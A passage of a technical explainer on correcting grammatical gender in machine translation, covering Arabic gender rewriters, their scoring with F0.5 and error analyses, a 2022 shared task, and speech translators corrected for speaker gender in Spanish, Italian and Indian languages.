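If the classifier misses a conflicting word, the later steps can't correct it. For example, if it labelled *sayyidat* as B, the output would be *sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sayyidat*, in which a man tells a group of men that he is glad to know them but addresses them as ladies.

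### Three ways to find a replacement

The program has three methods for replacing a word. It tries a lookup table first, then a morphological generator, and finally a neural model.

The lookup table comes from the corpus, where each gendered word is already paired with its other versions. For each possible replacement, the table holds a probability:

P(y | w_i, w_{i-1}, g)

Here w_i is the word to replace, w_{i-1} is the word before it, g is the label that the new word should have, and y is the possible replacement. The probability is the share of matching training examples in which the new word was y. Suppose *sayyidat* followed *ya* ten times in the training sentences, and the linguists' 2M+B versions used *sada* ("gentlemen") in eight of those cases and *rijal* ("men") in two. The probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and both words would be candidates.

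If the two words never occur together in the training sentences, the program ignores w_{i-1} and looks up w_i alone. If w_i never occurs either, the program uses the morphological generator, which relies on a dictionary and rules of word formation. It can split *bi-ma'rifatikunna* into *bi-* ("with"), *ma'rifa* and *-kunna*, then rebuild the word with *-kum*. Alhafni and colleagues extended the generator's dictionary so that it could produce a word in the other gender. The generator needs no training examples, but it can't change a word it doesn't recognize.

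The generator often returns several forms because it processes each word separately from its sentence. In the 2023 talk *Computational Modeling of Gender in Arabic*, Habash says that a written word in Standard Arabic has an average of 2.7 possible dictionary entries, and gives the example of ولعين, which can mean "infatuated", "and for an eye" or "and cursed".

Words the generator doesn't recognize go to the neural model, which reads a word letter by letter and writes a new one the same way. A gender tag before the first letter specifies the label the new word should have. Given *sa'ida* with a tag for 1M+B, the model should write *sa'id*. It has learned patterns of letters instead of a list of words, so it can attempt any word. It returns its three most probable answers.

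### Ranking the candidate sentences

If "ladies" has two possible replacements and the other two words have one each, there are two candidate sentences. If all three words had two replacements each, there would be eight. The program ranks the candidates by pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), a score that *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) tested on speech recognition and translation.

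To calculate it, the program hides one token (a word or a piece of a word) and has a language model estimate the probability of that token from all the others. It repeats this for every token and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(w_t | all the other tokens in W)

The table shows how this could work for the two candidates, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token.

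| Hidden word | Probability if the sentence ends in *sada* | Probability if it ends in *rijal* |
|---|---|---|
| *sa'id* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *haqqan* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *bi-ma'rifatikum* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *ya* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *sada* or *rijal* | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −6.26 | −8.05 |

The program would choose the sentence with *sada* because it has the higher score. All the candidates should already fit the target, so the ranking isn't meant to determine anyone's gender.

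The ranking model is another copy of CAMeLBERT, which Alhafni and colleagues trained further on sentences from the corpus. Results from Salazar and colleagues support both the use of an Arabic-only model and the further training. When they used PLL to choose among 100 candidate translations into German, a German model raised BLEU by about 0.8 points, while models covering more than 100 languages made almost no difference. In speech recognition, further training on text similar to the test material reduced errors.

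*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that PLL gives inflated scores to words outside the model's vocabulary. The model splits such a word into pieces, and when only one piece is hidden, the others make it easy to guess. Kauf and Ivanova got better results by also hiding the pieces to the right of the hidden one in the same word. The 2022 rewriter uses the original method, so a rare or odd replacement could score higher than a common one.

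### Matching edits and calculating F0.5

To score the rewriter, Alhafni and colleagues counted how many of its edits matched the linguists' edits. An edit is a place in the original sentence and the new text that goes there. Both have to match, so if the linguists wrote *sada*, a program that wrote *rijal* would get no credit, even though its sentence might be good Arabic.

Comparing edits is difficult because the same change can be described in several ways. To turn "feeds word into" into "feeds a word into", an editor can insert "a" or replace "word" with "a word". *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) solved this with a scoring program called MaxMatch, or M2, which considers the different ways to divide a program's changes into edits and picks the one that matches the most reference edits. For one English grammar corrector, MaxMatch counted 155 correct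 edits, while a competition's official scorer had counted 141. The problem is less serious for the Arabic rewriter, which replaces words one for one, than for systems that rewrite whole sentences.

Precision and recall count only the matching edits as correct. If the rewriter changes "glad" and "to know you" correctly but misses "ladies", its precision is 2 out of 2 and its recall is 2 out of 3, which gives an F0.5 of 90.9. If it changes all three words but writes *rijal* for the last one, precision and recall are both 2 out of 3, and its F0.5 is 66.7.

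In the F0.5 formula, 1.25 is 1 + 0.5² and 0.25 is 0.5². Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), who adopted the measure for a competition in correcting English grammar, describe it as giving precision twice the weight of recall.

On the 16,076 test sentences, each rewritten for all four targets, the best version of the rewriter had a precision of 88.86 and a recall of 86.69. Its F0.5 was therefore:

F0.5 = (1.25 × 88.86 × 86.69) / (0.25 × 88.86 + 86.69) = 9,629.1 / 108.9 = 88.42

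About 89 of every 100 edits the rewriter made were correct, and it made about 87 of every 100 edits the sentences needed.

The result held up on new sentences from the same source. For their competition, Alhafni and colleagues had linguists label and rewrite another 5,000 subtitle lines, and the rewriter scored 87.78 on the balanced version of that set. It scored lower, 77.43, on the test sentences from the first version of the corpus, which cover only the speaker. One likely reason is that its training sentences contain only about 3,500 masculine words for the speaker, compared with 17,400 for the listener. The counts for feminine words are the same. Gendered words are also rarer in the older test set, so each unnecessary edit lowers precision more.

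### What each component adds

Alhafni and colleagues tested the replacement methods separately and together on the development set. The last row adds extra training data.

| Replacement methods | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sentences copied unchanged) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.36 |
| Lookup | 88.22 | 71.22 | 84.20 | 96.54 |
| Generator | 84.48 | 75.29 | 82.47 | 96.96 |
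| Neural model | 84.62 | 73.32 | 82.09 | 96.75 |
| Lookup, then generator | 88.59 | 85.84 | 88.02 | 97.96 |
| Lookup, then generator, then neural model | 88.46 | 86.74 | 88.11 | 98.04 |
| All three, with extra training data | 88.67 | 86.84 | 88.30 | 98.05 |

(A program that makes no edits gets a precision of 100 by convention, since it makes no wrong ones.)

Of the three methods, lookup has the highest precision and the lowest recall, as one would expect from a method that copies the linguists' own changes and fails on any word it hasn't seen. It makes sense to try lookup first and use the generator for the remaining words. Adding the generator raised recall by almost 15 points without lowering precision.

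The neural model added very little after that. Recall rose by 0.9 points, precision fell slightly, and F0.5 rose by 0.09. The model did almost as well as the generator when used alone, but here it had few words left to work on.

BLEU is less informative here, since a program that changes nothing scores 89.36. Lookup alone has a higher F0.5 but a lower BLEU score than the generator alone.

Every version in the table that makes edits uses a classifier and the ranking model. It is unclear from these results how much the ranking helps, since Alhafni and colleagues did not test the program with a simpler way of choosing replacements, such as taking the most frequent one. They did build models that rewrite the whole sentence at once, and the best of these scored 79.14.

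To get more training data, the researchers had the rewriter produce all four versions of another 800,000 subtitle sentences, then trained parts of the rewriter on this output. The new data helped the classifier most, raising F0.5 from 88.11 to 88.28. Adding it to the lookup table lowered the score to 87.88, because the table stores examples directly, including the rewriter's mistakes. The best version used the new data only for the classifier and the neural model.

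The total gain was small, at 0.19 points on the development set (not statistically significant) and 0.25 on the test set (statistically significant). Alhafni and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences in these results could be due to chance.

### Most errors come from the labels

The development set has 6,647 sentences, and the rewriter produced four versions of each, or 26,588 in all. Alhafni and colleagues found errors in 1,475 of these (5.5%) and traced each one to a step in the program.

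| Target | Labelling | Replacement | Ranking | Total | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M/2M | 150 | 69 | 49 | 268 | 4.0% |
| 1F/2M | 194 | 50 | 35 | 279 | 4.2% |
| 1M/2F | 325 | 82 | 73 | 480 | 7.2% |
| 1F/2F | 324 | 66 | 58 | 448 | 6.7% |
| All | 993 | 267 | 215 | 1,475 | 5.5% |

Many outputs were easy to get right because the rewriter only had to copy the input. If the development set has the same mix of sentences as the whole corpus, about 28% of the outputs required a change, so a program that copied every input would have been wrong about 28% of the time. The rewriter was wrong 5.5% of the time. If all its errors were in outputs that required a change, it got about one in five of those wrong.

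Labelling caused 67.3% of the errors, replacement 18.1% and ranking 14.6%. A better classifier would therefore help much more than a better way to rank alternatives such as *sada* and *rijal*. Even perfect ranking, including of rare words, would remove only about one error in seven.

Errors were more common for feminine targets, especially feminine listeners. Changing the target listener from men to women raised the number of errors from 547 to 928. Changing the speaker the same way made little difference, and with a feminine listener it lowered the number from 480 to 448.

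The corpus has equal numbers of masculine and feminine words, so the imbalance must come from how the program handles them. When the target listener is a woman, the program has to change the masculine words. The classifier must therefore have missed more masculine than feminine listener words, or mistaken more neutral words for masculine ones than for feminine ones.

Alhafni and colleagues don't explain this, but *tarhal* suggests a reason. The feminine *tarhali* can only be addressed to a woman, while *tarhal* can mean either "you leave", said to a man, or "she leaves". When the target listener is a woman, the program fails to change *tarhal* if the classifier mistakes "you leave" for "she leaves", and changes it wrongly if the classifier makes the opposite mistake. Neither mistake matters when the target listener is a man, because *tarhal* stays the same.

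Some of the 1,475 errors may be acceptable Arabic. For the later competition, two linguists with the same instructions separately rewrote 500 sentences, and their versions were identical for 96.2% of them. Where they differed, a program that chose the second linguist's wording would have lost points when scored against the first's.

### Correcting Google's translations

Alhafni and colleagues also used the rewriter to post-edit Google Translate's output. They took the Arabic translations of the test set's English side from the September 2021 run described earlier, rewrote each sentence for all four targets, and compared the results with the matching references.

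| Target | BLEU before rewriting | BLEU after rewriting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M/2M | 13.59 | 13.71 | 0.12 |
| 1F/2M | 13.15 | 13.64 | 0.49 |
| 1M/2F | 11.38 | 13.30 | 1.92 |
| 1F/2F | 10.96 | 13.23 | 2.27 |

The score for two women rose by 2.27 points, while the score for two men hardly changed because most of the gendered words in Google's output were already masculine. The gap between them shrank by 82%, from 2.63 points to 0.48. Most of the remaining gap comes from the listener. After rewriting, changing only the speaker to a woman lowers the score by 0.07 points, and changing only the listener lowers it by 0.41, which fits the pattern of errors on the development set.

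This is good evidence that the program makes Google's output fit women better. The F0.5 score of 88.42 comes from subtitles that people wrote, and there are several reasons to expect a different result on machine translations. The score therefore does not mean that the program corrects 88% of Google's gender errors.

Nobody could calculate F0.5 for Google's output, because that requires a correct version of each translated sentence with only the gendered words changed, and the linguists wrote such versions only for the subtitles. BLEU compares Google's sentences with subtitles that often use different words, so it misses some of the rewriter's mistakes. If Google translated "glad" with an adjective that isn't in the reference subtitle, the BLEU score would be the same whether the rewriter gave that adjective the right gender, the wrong gender or a spelling that doesn't exist.

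Google's output was also overwhelmingly masculine, whereas half the gendered words in the balanced corpus are feminine. The rewriter has almost nothing to change for a male listener, but for a woman it has to change nearly all the listener words from masculine to feminine, the direction in which it made more errors. The average over four targets therefore probably overstates how well the rewriter works for women.

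Machine translations can also mix genders within a sentence, which subtitles rarely do. In examples from 2023 in Habash's talk, the words around a masculine noun agreed with it, but those around a feminine noun failed to agree in 8 of 18 cases. The classifier learned from sentences whose words agree, so it might make mistakes on a translation that mixes genders. But a program that checks each word separately could repair such a sentence by changing only the words that don't fit the target. Alhafni and colleagues did not measure which happens more often. Agreement may be less of a problem with language models, since Habash found ChatGPT's translations consistent, though they still gave only one choice of gender.

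The rewriter also never uses the English sentence. It has learned from the corpus to replace *abi* ("my dad") with *ummi* ("my mum") when the target is a feminine listener (2F), which is correct for the rewriting task. But if a user has chosen a feminine listener for a whole conversation and one line is addressed to the speaker's dad, the rewriter will make a correct translation wrong.

### Only Standard Arabic, and only "I" and "you"

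The classifier and the ranking model come from a language model of Modern Standard Arabic, and the generator's dictionary covers the same variety. Most Arabic speakers have a dialect as their mother tongue. Dialects are mainly spoken and have no official spelling, but Habash notes that people increasingly write them on social media.

Dialects also mark gender differently. Standard Arabic has separate words for "you" when addressing several men (*antum*) and several women (*antunna*), but Habash lists the dialect form *intu* as gender-neutral. In Standard Arabic *faransiyya* is the feminine singular of "French", but in some dialects it can also be the plural. A program built only for Standard Arabic could misclassify a remark to a group of French people as one addressed to a woman, and wrongly change it to the masculine singular. Alhafni and colleagues report test results only for Standard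 Arabic and name dialects as future work.

The rewriter is also limited to words about the speaker and the listener. If a translation has *ukhti mut'ab*, "my sister is tired" with a masculine adjective, the program should leave the error in place whatever target the user chooses. It should also leave the genders of the doctors and bakers in the occupation tests unchanged, because they are nearly always third persons. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022), which describes a web version of the program, lists third persons among the planned additions. Including them would make the task harder for both the program and the user. A sentence has one speaker and one listener or group of listeners, but it can mention any number of other people, and the user would have to give a gender for each.

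## Earlier and rival Arabic rewriters, most of which regenerate the whole sentence

The 2022 rewriter replaces individual words and copies everything else. Most other Arabic rewriters read the original and write out a complete new sentence, including the words that should stay the same. They can use the whole sentence when choosing a form, but they can also garble words that have nothing to do with gender.

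### Identifying the gender, then converting the sentence

Habash and colleagues built the first of these systems in 2019. Like the first version of the corpus, it covers only the speaker's gender. A classifier first labels the whole sentence masculine, feminine or B. If the label fits the target gender, the program returns the sentence unchanged. If not, a model rewrites it letter by letter, turning *ana rahila* ("I'm leaving", said by a woman) into *ana rahil*, for example. The system uses a separate model for each direction.

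The classifier uses sequences of letters and words, plus grammatical information such as "feminine singular adjective". The researchers also wrote a simple rule by hand after studying 100 sentences. It looks for a first-person marker like "I", followed by a singular adjective or a singular noun for a person. The rule did almost as well, with an average F1 of 77 compared with the classifier's 83.

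Only about one in six of the 8,566 training sentences marks the speaker's gender. To give the rewriting models more examples, Habash and colleagues generated 226,175 short pairs, such as the masculine and feminine forms of "I was not happy".

They also tried a one-step version without the classifier. It passes every sentence through a model for the target gender, which has to learn when to leave a sentence unchanged. The table gives BLEU scores for the test sentences and for Google Translate's version of them.

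| System | Subtitles, masculine | Subtitles, feminine | Google, masculine | Google, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 97.05 | 97.05 | 11.91 | 11.18 |
| One step | 96.12 | 95.93 | 12.54 | 12.08 |
| Two steps | 98.22 | 98.31 | 11.96 | 11.42 |

The one-step version made the subtitles worse overall, while the two-step version improved them. On Google's output, the one-step version scored highest. Habash and colleagues suspect that the classifier did badly there because it was trained only on clean Arabic, not on machine translations.

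But much of the one-step version's gain on Google's output probably has nothing to do with gender. That output was already about ten to one masculine, so a masculine target required few changes, yet the masculine score rose by 0.63 points. The model had learned to write subtitles, and it may have moved Google's spelling or punctuation closer to the references. The gap between the masculine and feminine scores is a better measure of how well each version handled gender. It shrank from 0.73 points to 0.46 with one step and 0.54 with two, so the one-step version's lead was small.

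Both versions sometimes damaged the text. They write letter by letter, so they can produce words that don't exist. In one case, *lil-daghdagha* ("for tickling") lost its ending and became nonsense. Other outputs repeated themselves at length or stopped early, though Habash and colleagues say this was infrequent.

### One model for both genders

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020), in *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, replaced the separate parts with one model. It also reads and writes letter by letter, but receives the target gender as an extra input each time it chooses a letter. Without a separate classifier, it must learn which words to change while learning how to change them.

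Each input letter comes with information from a dictionary-based analyser about whether its word can be masculine or feminine. This helps because an Arabic word's ending doesn't reliably show its gender. Without the analyser, F0.5 on the development set fell from 71.2 to 65.6. Training a separate model for each gender lowered it to 60.0, probably because each model then had half as many examples.

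The next table compares the systems on the test sentences from the first corpus. The lookup table works like the one in the 2022 rewriter.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 70.8 | 48.9 | 64.9 |
| 2019, two steps | 77.7 | 52.0 | 70.8 |
| 2020, one model | 79.0 | 60.3 | 74.4 |
| 2022, word by word | 78.6 | 73.2 | 77.4 |

Most of the improvement since 2019 came from recall. The 2022 rewriter was no more precise than the 2020 model, but it made 73% of the necessary changes instead of 60%. It also learned from the larger second corpus, so its design may not account for all of the gain. Alhafni and colleagues did not report testing the 2020 model on machine translations.

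They did check every error the 2020 model made on the development set. It got 128 words wrong, and 87 of these (68%) were gendered words that it should have changed but left alone. About a quarter of those were in sentences as simple as *ana fannan ya sayyidi* ("I'm an artist, sir"), where the model failed to change *fannan* to the feminine *fannana*.

The likely reason is that copying is nearly always correct in this task. About five sixths of the sentences are B, and half of the rest already fit the target, so the right output is identical to the input about 92% of the time. The model therefore had few examples of changing a word. The balanced corpus contains only 2,330 gendered words, and a model that has had no examples of the feminine of "artist" will tend to copy the masculine. In their 2022 paper, Alhafni and colleagues also blamed the shortage of training data, and cited the 68% when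 explaining why they switched to editing word by word.

Missed changes were more common when the target was feminine (52) than when it was masculine (35). Feminine words usually have a distinctive ending, which probably made them easier for the model to recognize in the input.

Another 31 errors were wrong changes. In nine, the model left out a case ending, writing *mashghul* instead of *mashghulan* in "I was busy", which many readers would accept. In another nine, it changed a word that has only one form, for instance by adding a feminine ending to the verb "I represent". Eight contained odd letters, such as ققق (*qqq*) for "worried". In the remaining ten of the 128, the reference sentence was wrong and the model's output was correct.

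### Five teams in the 2022 competition

Alhafni and colleagues organized their 2022 competition partly to attract other researchers to the problem. Fifteen teams registered and five took part. The participants could use any unlabelled text but no hand-labelled data from outside the corpus, and they submitted rewrites of new sentences without seeing the reference rewrites.

The new test set began as 5,000 subtitle lines, of which 2,182 contained gendered words. Balancing the genders brought it to 7,318 lines. Two annotators gave the same labels to 98.0% of a sample and wrote identical rewrites for 96.2% of it.

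All five teams started from existing language models, but they used them differently:

- Cairo Team, from Microsoft, used classifiers to find the words that needed changing and four models, one for each target, to regenerate the sentence. Its program then took only the replacements for those words from the new sentence and kept the rest of the original.
- CasaNLP used the organisers' classifier and put a gender tag next to each word that needed changing. A model called AraT5 then regenerated the whole sentence.
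- UDEL-NLP put one tag for the target at the start of the sentence and let its own model, ArabicT5, find the words.
- Qaddoumi spelled the Arabic in Latin letters and trained an English grammar corrector on it.
- Distinguishers was the only team to rewrite word by word. It used the organisers' classifier and passed each word that needed changing to a model without the rest of the sentence.

To rewrite "Really glad to know you, ladies" for a man speaking to men, CasaNLP's model would receive all five Arabic words with tags on three of them. The Distinguishers' model would receive "glad", "to know you" and "ladies" one at a time.

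| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo Team | 76.26 | 72.27 | 75.42 | 94.89 |
| Qaddoumi | 56.49 | 77.06 | 59.68 | 88.53 |
| UDEL-NLP | 57.10 | 68.61 | 59.08 | 91.02 |
| CasaNLP | 51.05 | 84.60 | 55.45 | 86.06 |
| Distinguishers | 20.93 | 19.03 | 20.52 | 84.89 |
| Organisers' 2022 rewriter | 88.50 | 84.98 | 87.78 | 97.62 |

Cairo Team won because of its precision, but it was still 12 points behind the organisers' existing system.

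The Distinguishers' word-by-word entry came last, so editing single words doesn't guarantee a good result. Its low score probably comes from the replacements, since it made about 91 edits for every 100 needed, but only 19 were correct. CasaNLP used the same classifier and made 85 correct edits per 100 needed. The organisers' rewriter also generates replacements without context, but it relies mostly on its lookup table and dictionary.

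### Most of CasaNLP's wrong edits were punctuation

Alhafni and colleagues found that many of the unwanted changes in the outputs involved punctuation. When they removed all punctuation and scored the systems again, CasaNLP's F0.5 rose from 55.45 to 87.04, which would have put it first among the teams.

CasaNLP's precision rose from 51.05 to 87.72, while its recall hardly changed (84.60 before, 84.45 after). So the program was already making the right gender changes, but also many other changes that counted as errors.

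The same figures give the number of wrong edits. For every 100 edits the sentences needed, CasaNLP made 84.6 correctly. These were 51.05% of all its edits, so it made about 166, of which 81 were wrong. Without punctuation, only 12 were wrong. The table gives the same calculation for every system.

| System | F0.5 without punctuation | Wrong edits per 100 needed | Same, without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
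| CasaNLP | 87.04 | 81 | 12 |
| Cairo Team | 83.76 | 22 | 10 |
| UDEL-NLP | 70.22 | 52 | 28 |
| Qaddoumi | 63.35 | 59 | 50 |
| Distinguishers | 20.41 | 72 | 72 |
| Organisers' 2022 rewriter | 87.65 | 11 | 11 |

Ignoring punctuation doesn't raise the score of the organisers' rewriter, because it never changes punctuation. CasaNLP then scores only 0.6 points lower. A model that regenerates the whole sentence can therefore leave most other words unchanged if tags mark the ones to change. UDEL-NLP and Qaddoumi did not tag individual words, and they still made 28 and 50 wrong edits, respectively, for every 100 edits needed. The teams also used different language models, so tagging may not explain the whole difference.

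F0.5 counts a changed comma as one wrong edit, the same as addressing a man as a woman, so the official score is a poor measure of how well CasaNLP's program handles gender. But the task also requires leaving the rest of the sentence alone, and users can reasonably complain about altered punctuation. A developer could probably fix most of the punctuation changes by copying the original punctuation back into the output. Unwanted changes to words are harder to undo, because a program would have to know which changes were intended.

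Counting words would not have revealed the problem. CasaNLP's output was within 0.02% of the correct length, closer than any other team's.

BLEU can hide unwanted changes too. *Generative Approach for Gender Rewriting Task with ArabicT5* (Alrowili and Vijay-Shanker, 2022) describes the UDEL-NLP entry, a simpler alternative to the organisers' multi-step system. On the development set, its largest model nearly matched the organisers' system on BLEU (98.0 against 98.1) and had slightly higher recall (87.1 against 86.8). But its precision was only 73.0, against 88.8, so it made about three times as many wrong edits. Making the model larger barely helped, raising F0.5 from 74.4 for the smallest ArabicT5 to 75.4 for the largest.

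That model's recall fell sharply, to 68.6, on the competition's new sentences. The organisers' rewriter lost only about two points of recall, so the new sentences can't have been much harder. Neither paper explains the drop.

### Tests with ChatGPT and other language models

Researchers have since used the corpus to test general-purpose language models on a simpler task. *Dolphin* (Nagoudi, El-Shangiti and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a collection of Arabic tests, where the model has to rewrite a sentence in the opposite gender instead of fitting it to a chosen speaker and listener. In one example, the model has to change the feminine *targhabin* ("you want") to the masculine *targhab* in a question about whether the listener wants their mother to stay.

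In *GPTAraEval*, Khondaker, Nagoudi and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 200 sentences from the corpus. They compared it with AraT5 and with BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model. They trained AraT5 on the task, but gave ChatGPT and BLOOMZ at most ten examples in the prompt.

| Model | BLEU with no examples | BLEU with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 41.59 | 62.62 |
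| BLOOMZ | 76.67 | 12.73 |
| AraT5 (trained on the task) | 99.64 | – |

ChatGPT scored far below AraT5, but these scores don't show how often it got the gender right, because it may have changed the gender correctly but also reworded the sentence. BLOOMZ's 76.67 may be no higher than the score for copying the input unchanged. On other tasks in the same study, GPT-4 gave BLOOMZ's answers poor marks, mostly for repeating the input. Khondaker and colleagues don't report the score for copying or F0.5, either of which would have helped settle this.

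The sample of 200 may also be unrepresentative, since AraT5 scored only 91.19 on the full test set.

The same study did use F0.5 to score Arabic grammar correction, which also requires fixing some words and leaving the rest alone. ChatGPT scored 48.72 and AraT5 scored 67.54, which suggests that ChatGPT was also worse at making limited edits in 2023. Newer models may behave differently.

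## Correcting speech translation to match the speaker

The Arabic rewriters need a stated target gender because written English rarely shows the gender of "I" or "you". A speech translator also receives a recording of the speaker, and it can often predict a gender from the voice. The English sentence "I have become a student" is the same for any speaker, but the Italian for "become" should be *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man.

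Whether a system can use the speaker's voice depends on its design. A cascaded system transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, so its translation model receives only text. A direct system translates the recording without transcribing it first.

### Gender tags in a 2018 English-Arabic system

A developer can give a cascaded system the speaker's gender by adding it to the transcript. In *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018) put gender tags for the speaker and listener at the end of the English sentence and trained a translation model to follow them.

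To get training examples, the researchers wrote rules that find gender in Arabic subtitles. For instance, if a masculine adjective follows "I", the speaker is masculine. Unwritten vowels make some verbs ambiguous (أصبحت can mean "I became", "you became" or "she became"), so the rules also checked the English line for "I" or "you". The rules labelled 900,000 of 4 million sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, at least 92% of the labels were correct for each combination of person and gender, but the rules missed between 29% and 50% of the cases they should have labelled.

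Elaraby and colleagues assumed that a separate program would detect the speaker's gender from the voice. Because such a program labels every sentence, even "It's raining", they wrote more rules to pick out English sentences that probably need gendered Arabic, such as "I am" followed by an adjective, and sent only those to the model trained on tags. BLEU rose from 20.0 to 22.2 on 300 such sentences, and from 20.5 to 21.1 on the full test set of 1,300.

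The test supplied the genders as labels, so its results don't include the mistakes a voice detector would make. Elaraby and colleagues cite studies in which programs identified adults' gender almost perfectly from clean recordings. They also cite one in which a program that sorted voices into men, women and children was right only 85% of the time.

The speaker's voice also gives no information about the listener's gender. Yet of 1,000 subtitle sentences that Elaraby and colleagues checked by hand, 46.9% depended only on the listener's gender and 3.1% only on the speaker's. In a two-way conversation, a system can detect the listener's gender once that person speaks, but not in time for the opening remark, and never for somebody who only listens.

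### How GPT-4 corrected the training data

Hand-written rules for Arabic don't work for other languages. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems*, instead used GPT-4 to correct Spanish and Italian translations, then trained a direct speech translator on the corrected text. This translator should produce the right gender without a separate rewriting step.

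Their original translator had learned its masculine default from Microsoft's text translation service. It was trained on 75,000 hours of English speech paired with translations by that service, which had no access to the voices, so many recordings of women came with masculine translations. Men also outnumbered women by about two to one in the recordings with a gender label.

Correcting all 90 million recordings would have been expensive, so Bansal and colleagues kept only those whose English transcript had a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my", which was 19.4% of the data. They then drew 2 million of these, half spoken by men and half by women. The filter loses few relevant sentences, because 97.8% of those in their development set had such a pronoun.

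They gave GPT-4 a translation and asked for a version that fits a woman speaker, with as few changes as possible and no change to anybody else's gender. It had to work in steps:

1. Find the gendered words that refer to the speaker and decide which gender they show.
2. If they are feminine, or show no gender, or refer to a group of speakers, return the text unchanged.
3. If they are masculine, make only those words feminine.

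The GPT-4 prompt included worked examples. One uses the Italian sentence *Lo so ci sono passato e mi sono sentito bene* ("I know, I've been through it and I felt good"). The sample answer identifies *passato* and *sentito* as masculine words referring to the speaker, then changes them to the feminine *passata* and *sentita*. GPT-4 should leave *questo lo fa sentire molto bene come medico* ("this makes him feel very good as a doctor") unchanged, because the doctor is not the speaker. A matching prompt produced the masculine versions.

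With ten worked examples, GPT-4 got the speaker's gender right in 94% of cases in Spanish and 93% in Italian. When the examples left out the reasoning, it sometimes changed other people's gender too. The percentages cover only gendered words, so they don't show whether GPT-4 also reworded the rest of the sentence, as ChatGPT may have done in the 2023 Arabic test. Correcting only the speaker's gender also leaves a masculine "you" unchanged, which would be a serious gap in Arabic.

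### One translator with three modes

GPT-4 produced a masculine and a feminine version of each translation, and Bansal and colleagues combined them with the recordings in different ways to train three modes:

| Mode | Recordings of men | Recordings of women |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Masculine text | Feminine text |
| Masculine | Masculine text | Masculine text |
| Feminine | Feminine text | Feminine text |

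A tag at the start of the output specifies the language and the mode. In automatic mode, the translator can learn to choose the gender from the voice. In the other two modes, men's and women's recordings are paired with the same kind of text, so the translator has to learn to follow the tag instead of the voice. Bansal and colleagues also trained a simpler version that has only the automatic behaviour.

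Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is larger when the model's output is worse. The usual loss for a translator depends only on the translation. Bansal and colleagues added a term to make the encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound, retain information about the speaker's gender. A small classifier guesses the gender from the encoder's output at each moment of the recording, and the new term adds up its errors:

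L_gender = Σ CE(o_t, g)

Here o_t is the classifier's guess at moment t, g is the speaker's labelled gender, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct gender. If that probability is 0.9, the moment adds 0.11 to the loss. If it is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, it adds 0.69. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = 0.1 × L_gender + 0.9 × L_translation

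About a fifth of the data in this second round of training had no first-person pronouns and kept its original translation. BLEU fell when this share was smaller, and accuracy for women fell when it was larger, although the gender term reduced the drop in accuracy.

### Results by language and gender

Bansal and colleagues tested the translators on Must-SHE, a set of sentences from recorded TED talks with human translations. The set also includes the other-gender form of each gendered word in the translations. Their main test used sentences like "I am a teacher", where the English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender.

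Accuracy here is the percentage of listed words with the correct gender, counting only those the system produced in either gender. Writing *diventato* where the reference has *diventata* is an error, but the word isn't counted if the system avoids the verb. The figures are therefore higher than those of Cabrera and Niehues, who counted a synonym as a miss.

| System | Spanish, men | Spanish, women | Italian, men | Italian, women |
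|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translator | 98.6% | 10.1% | 96.6% | 8.8% |
| Automatic only | 96.9% | 87.1% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Three modes, set to automatic | 91.1% | 81.1% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| SeamlessM4T (Meta) | 97.8% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 14.7% |
| Canary (Nvidia) | 98.2% | 10.8% | – | – |

Before the correction, about nine in ten gendered words for women were masculine. Training on the corrected text raised accuracy for women by 77 points in Spanish and 76 in Italian, and lowered it for men by less than two points. BLEU rose by 3.9 points in Spanish and 2.5 in Italian on women's sentences, and fell by 0.7 and 0.1 on men's. Accuracy also rose by two to three points on sentences where the English states the gender, as in "She is a doctor".

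Adding the two manual modes lowered scores by about six points for men and four to six for women. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated training. The manual modes themselves were right for 87.5% to 90.2% of the words, averaged over all speakers.

If the test has about as many words from men as from women, a user who wants masculine forms would do slightly better with the uncorrected translator than with the masculine mode. On that assumption, the uncorrected translator produced masculine forms about 94% of the time in both Spanish and Italian, compared with 90.2% in Spanish and 88.2% in Italian for the masculine mode. The correction mainly helps users who want feminine forms, which the feminine mode produced 89.1% of the time in Spanish and 87.5% in Italian.

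### HGAST, a correction layer for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati

Only developers who can retrain the translator can use Bansal and colleagues' method. HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation) instead corrects the translator's output, as the Arabic rewriters do. The Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced HGAST in September 2026, and Chandresh Kumar Maurya led the team.

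HGAST translates from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati by working on top of an existing system, and it mainly changes verbs. For "I went", a Hindi-speaking man says *gaya* and a woman *gayi*, but translators often give women the masculine form. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps:

1. A program detects the speaker's gender from the voice.
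2. It examines the structure of the translated sentence to find the right verb form.
3. A language model, limited to verified substitutions, replaces the wrong words.
4. A final check makes sure that the meaning, grammar and sentence structure have not changed.

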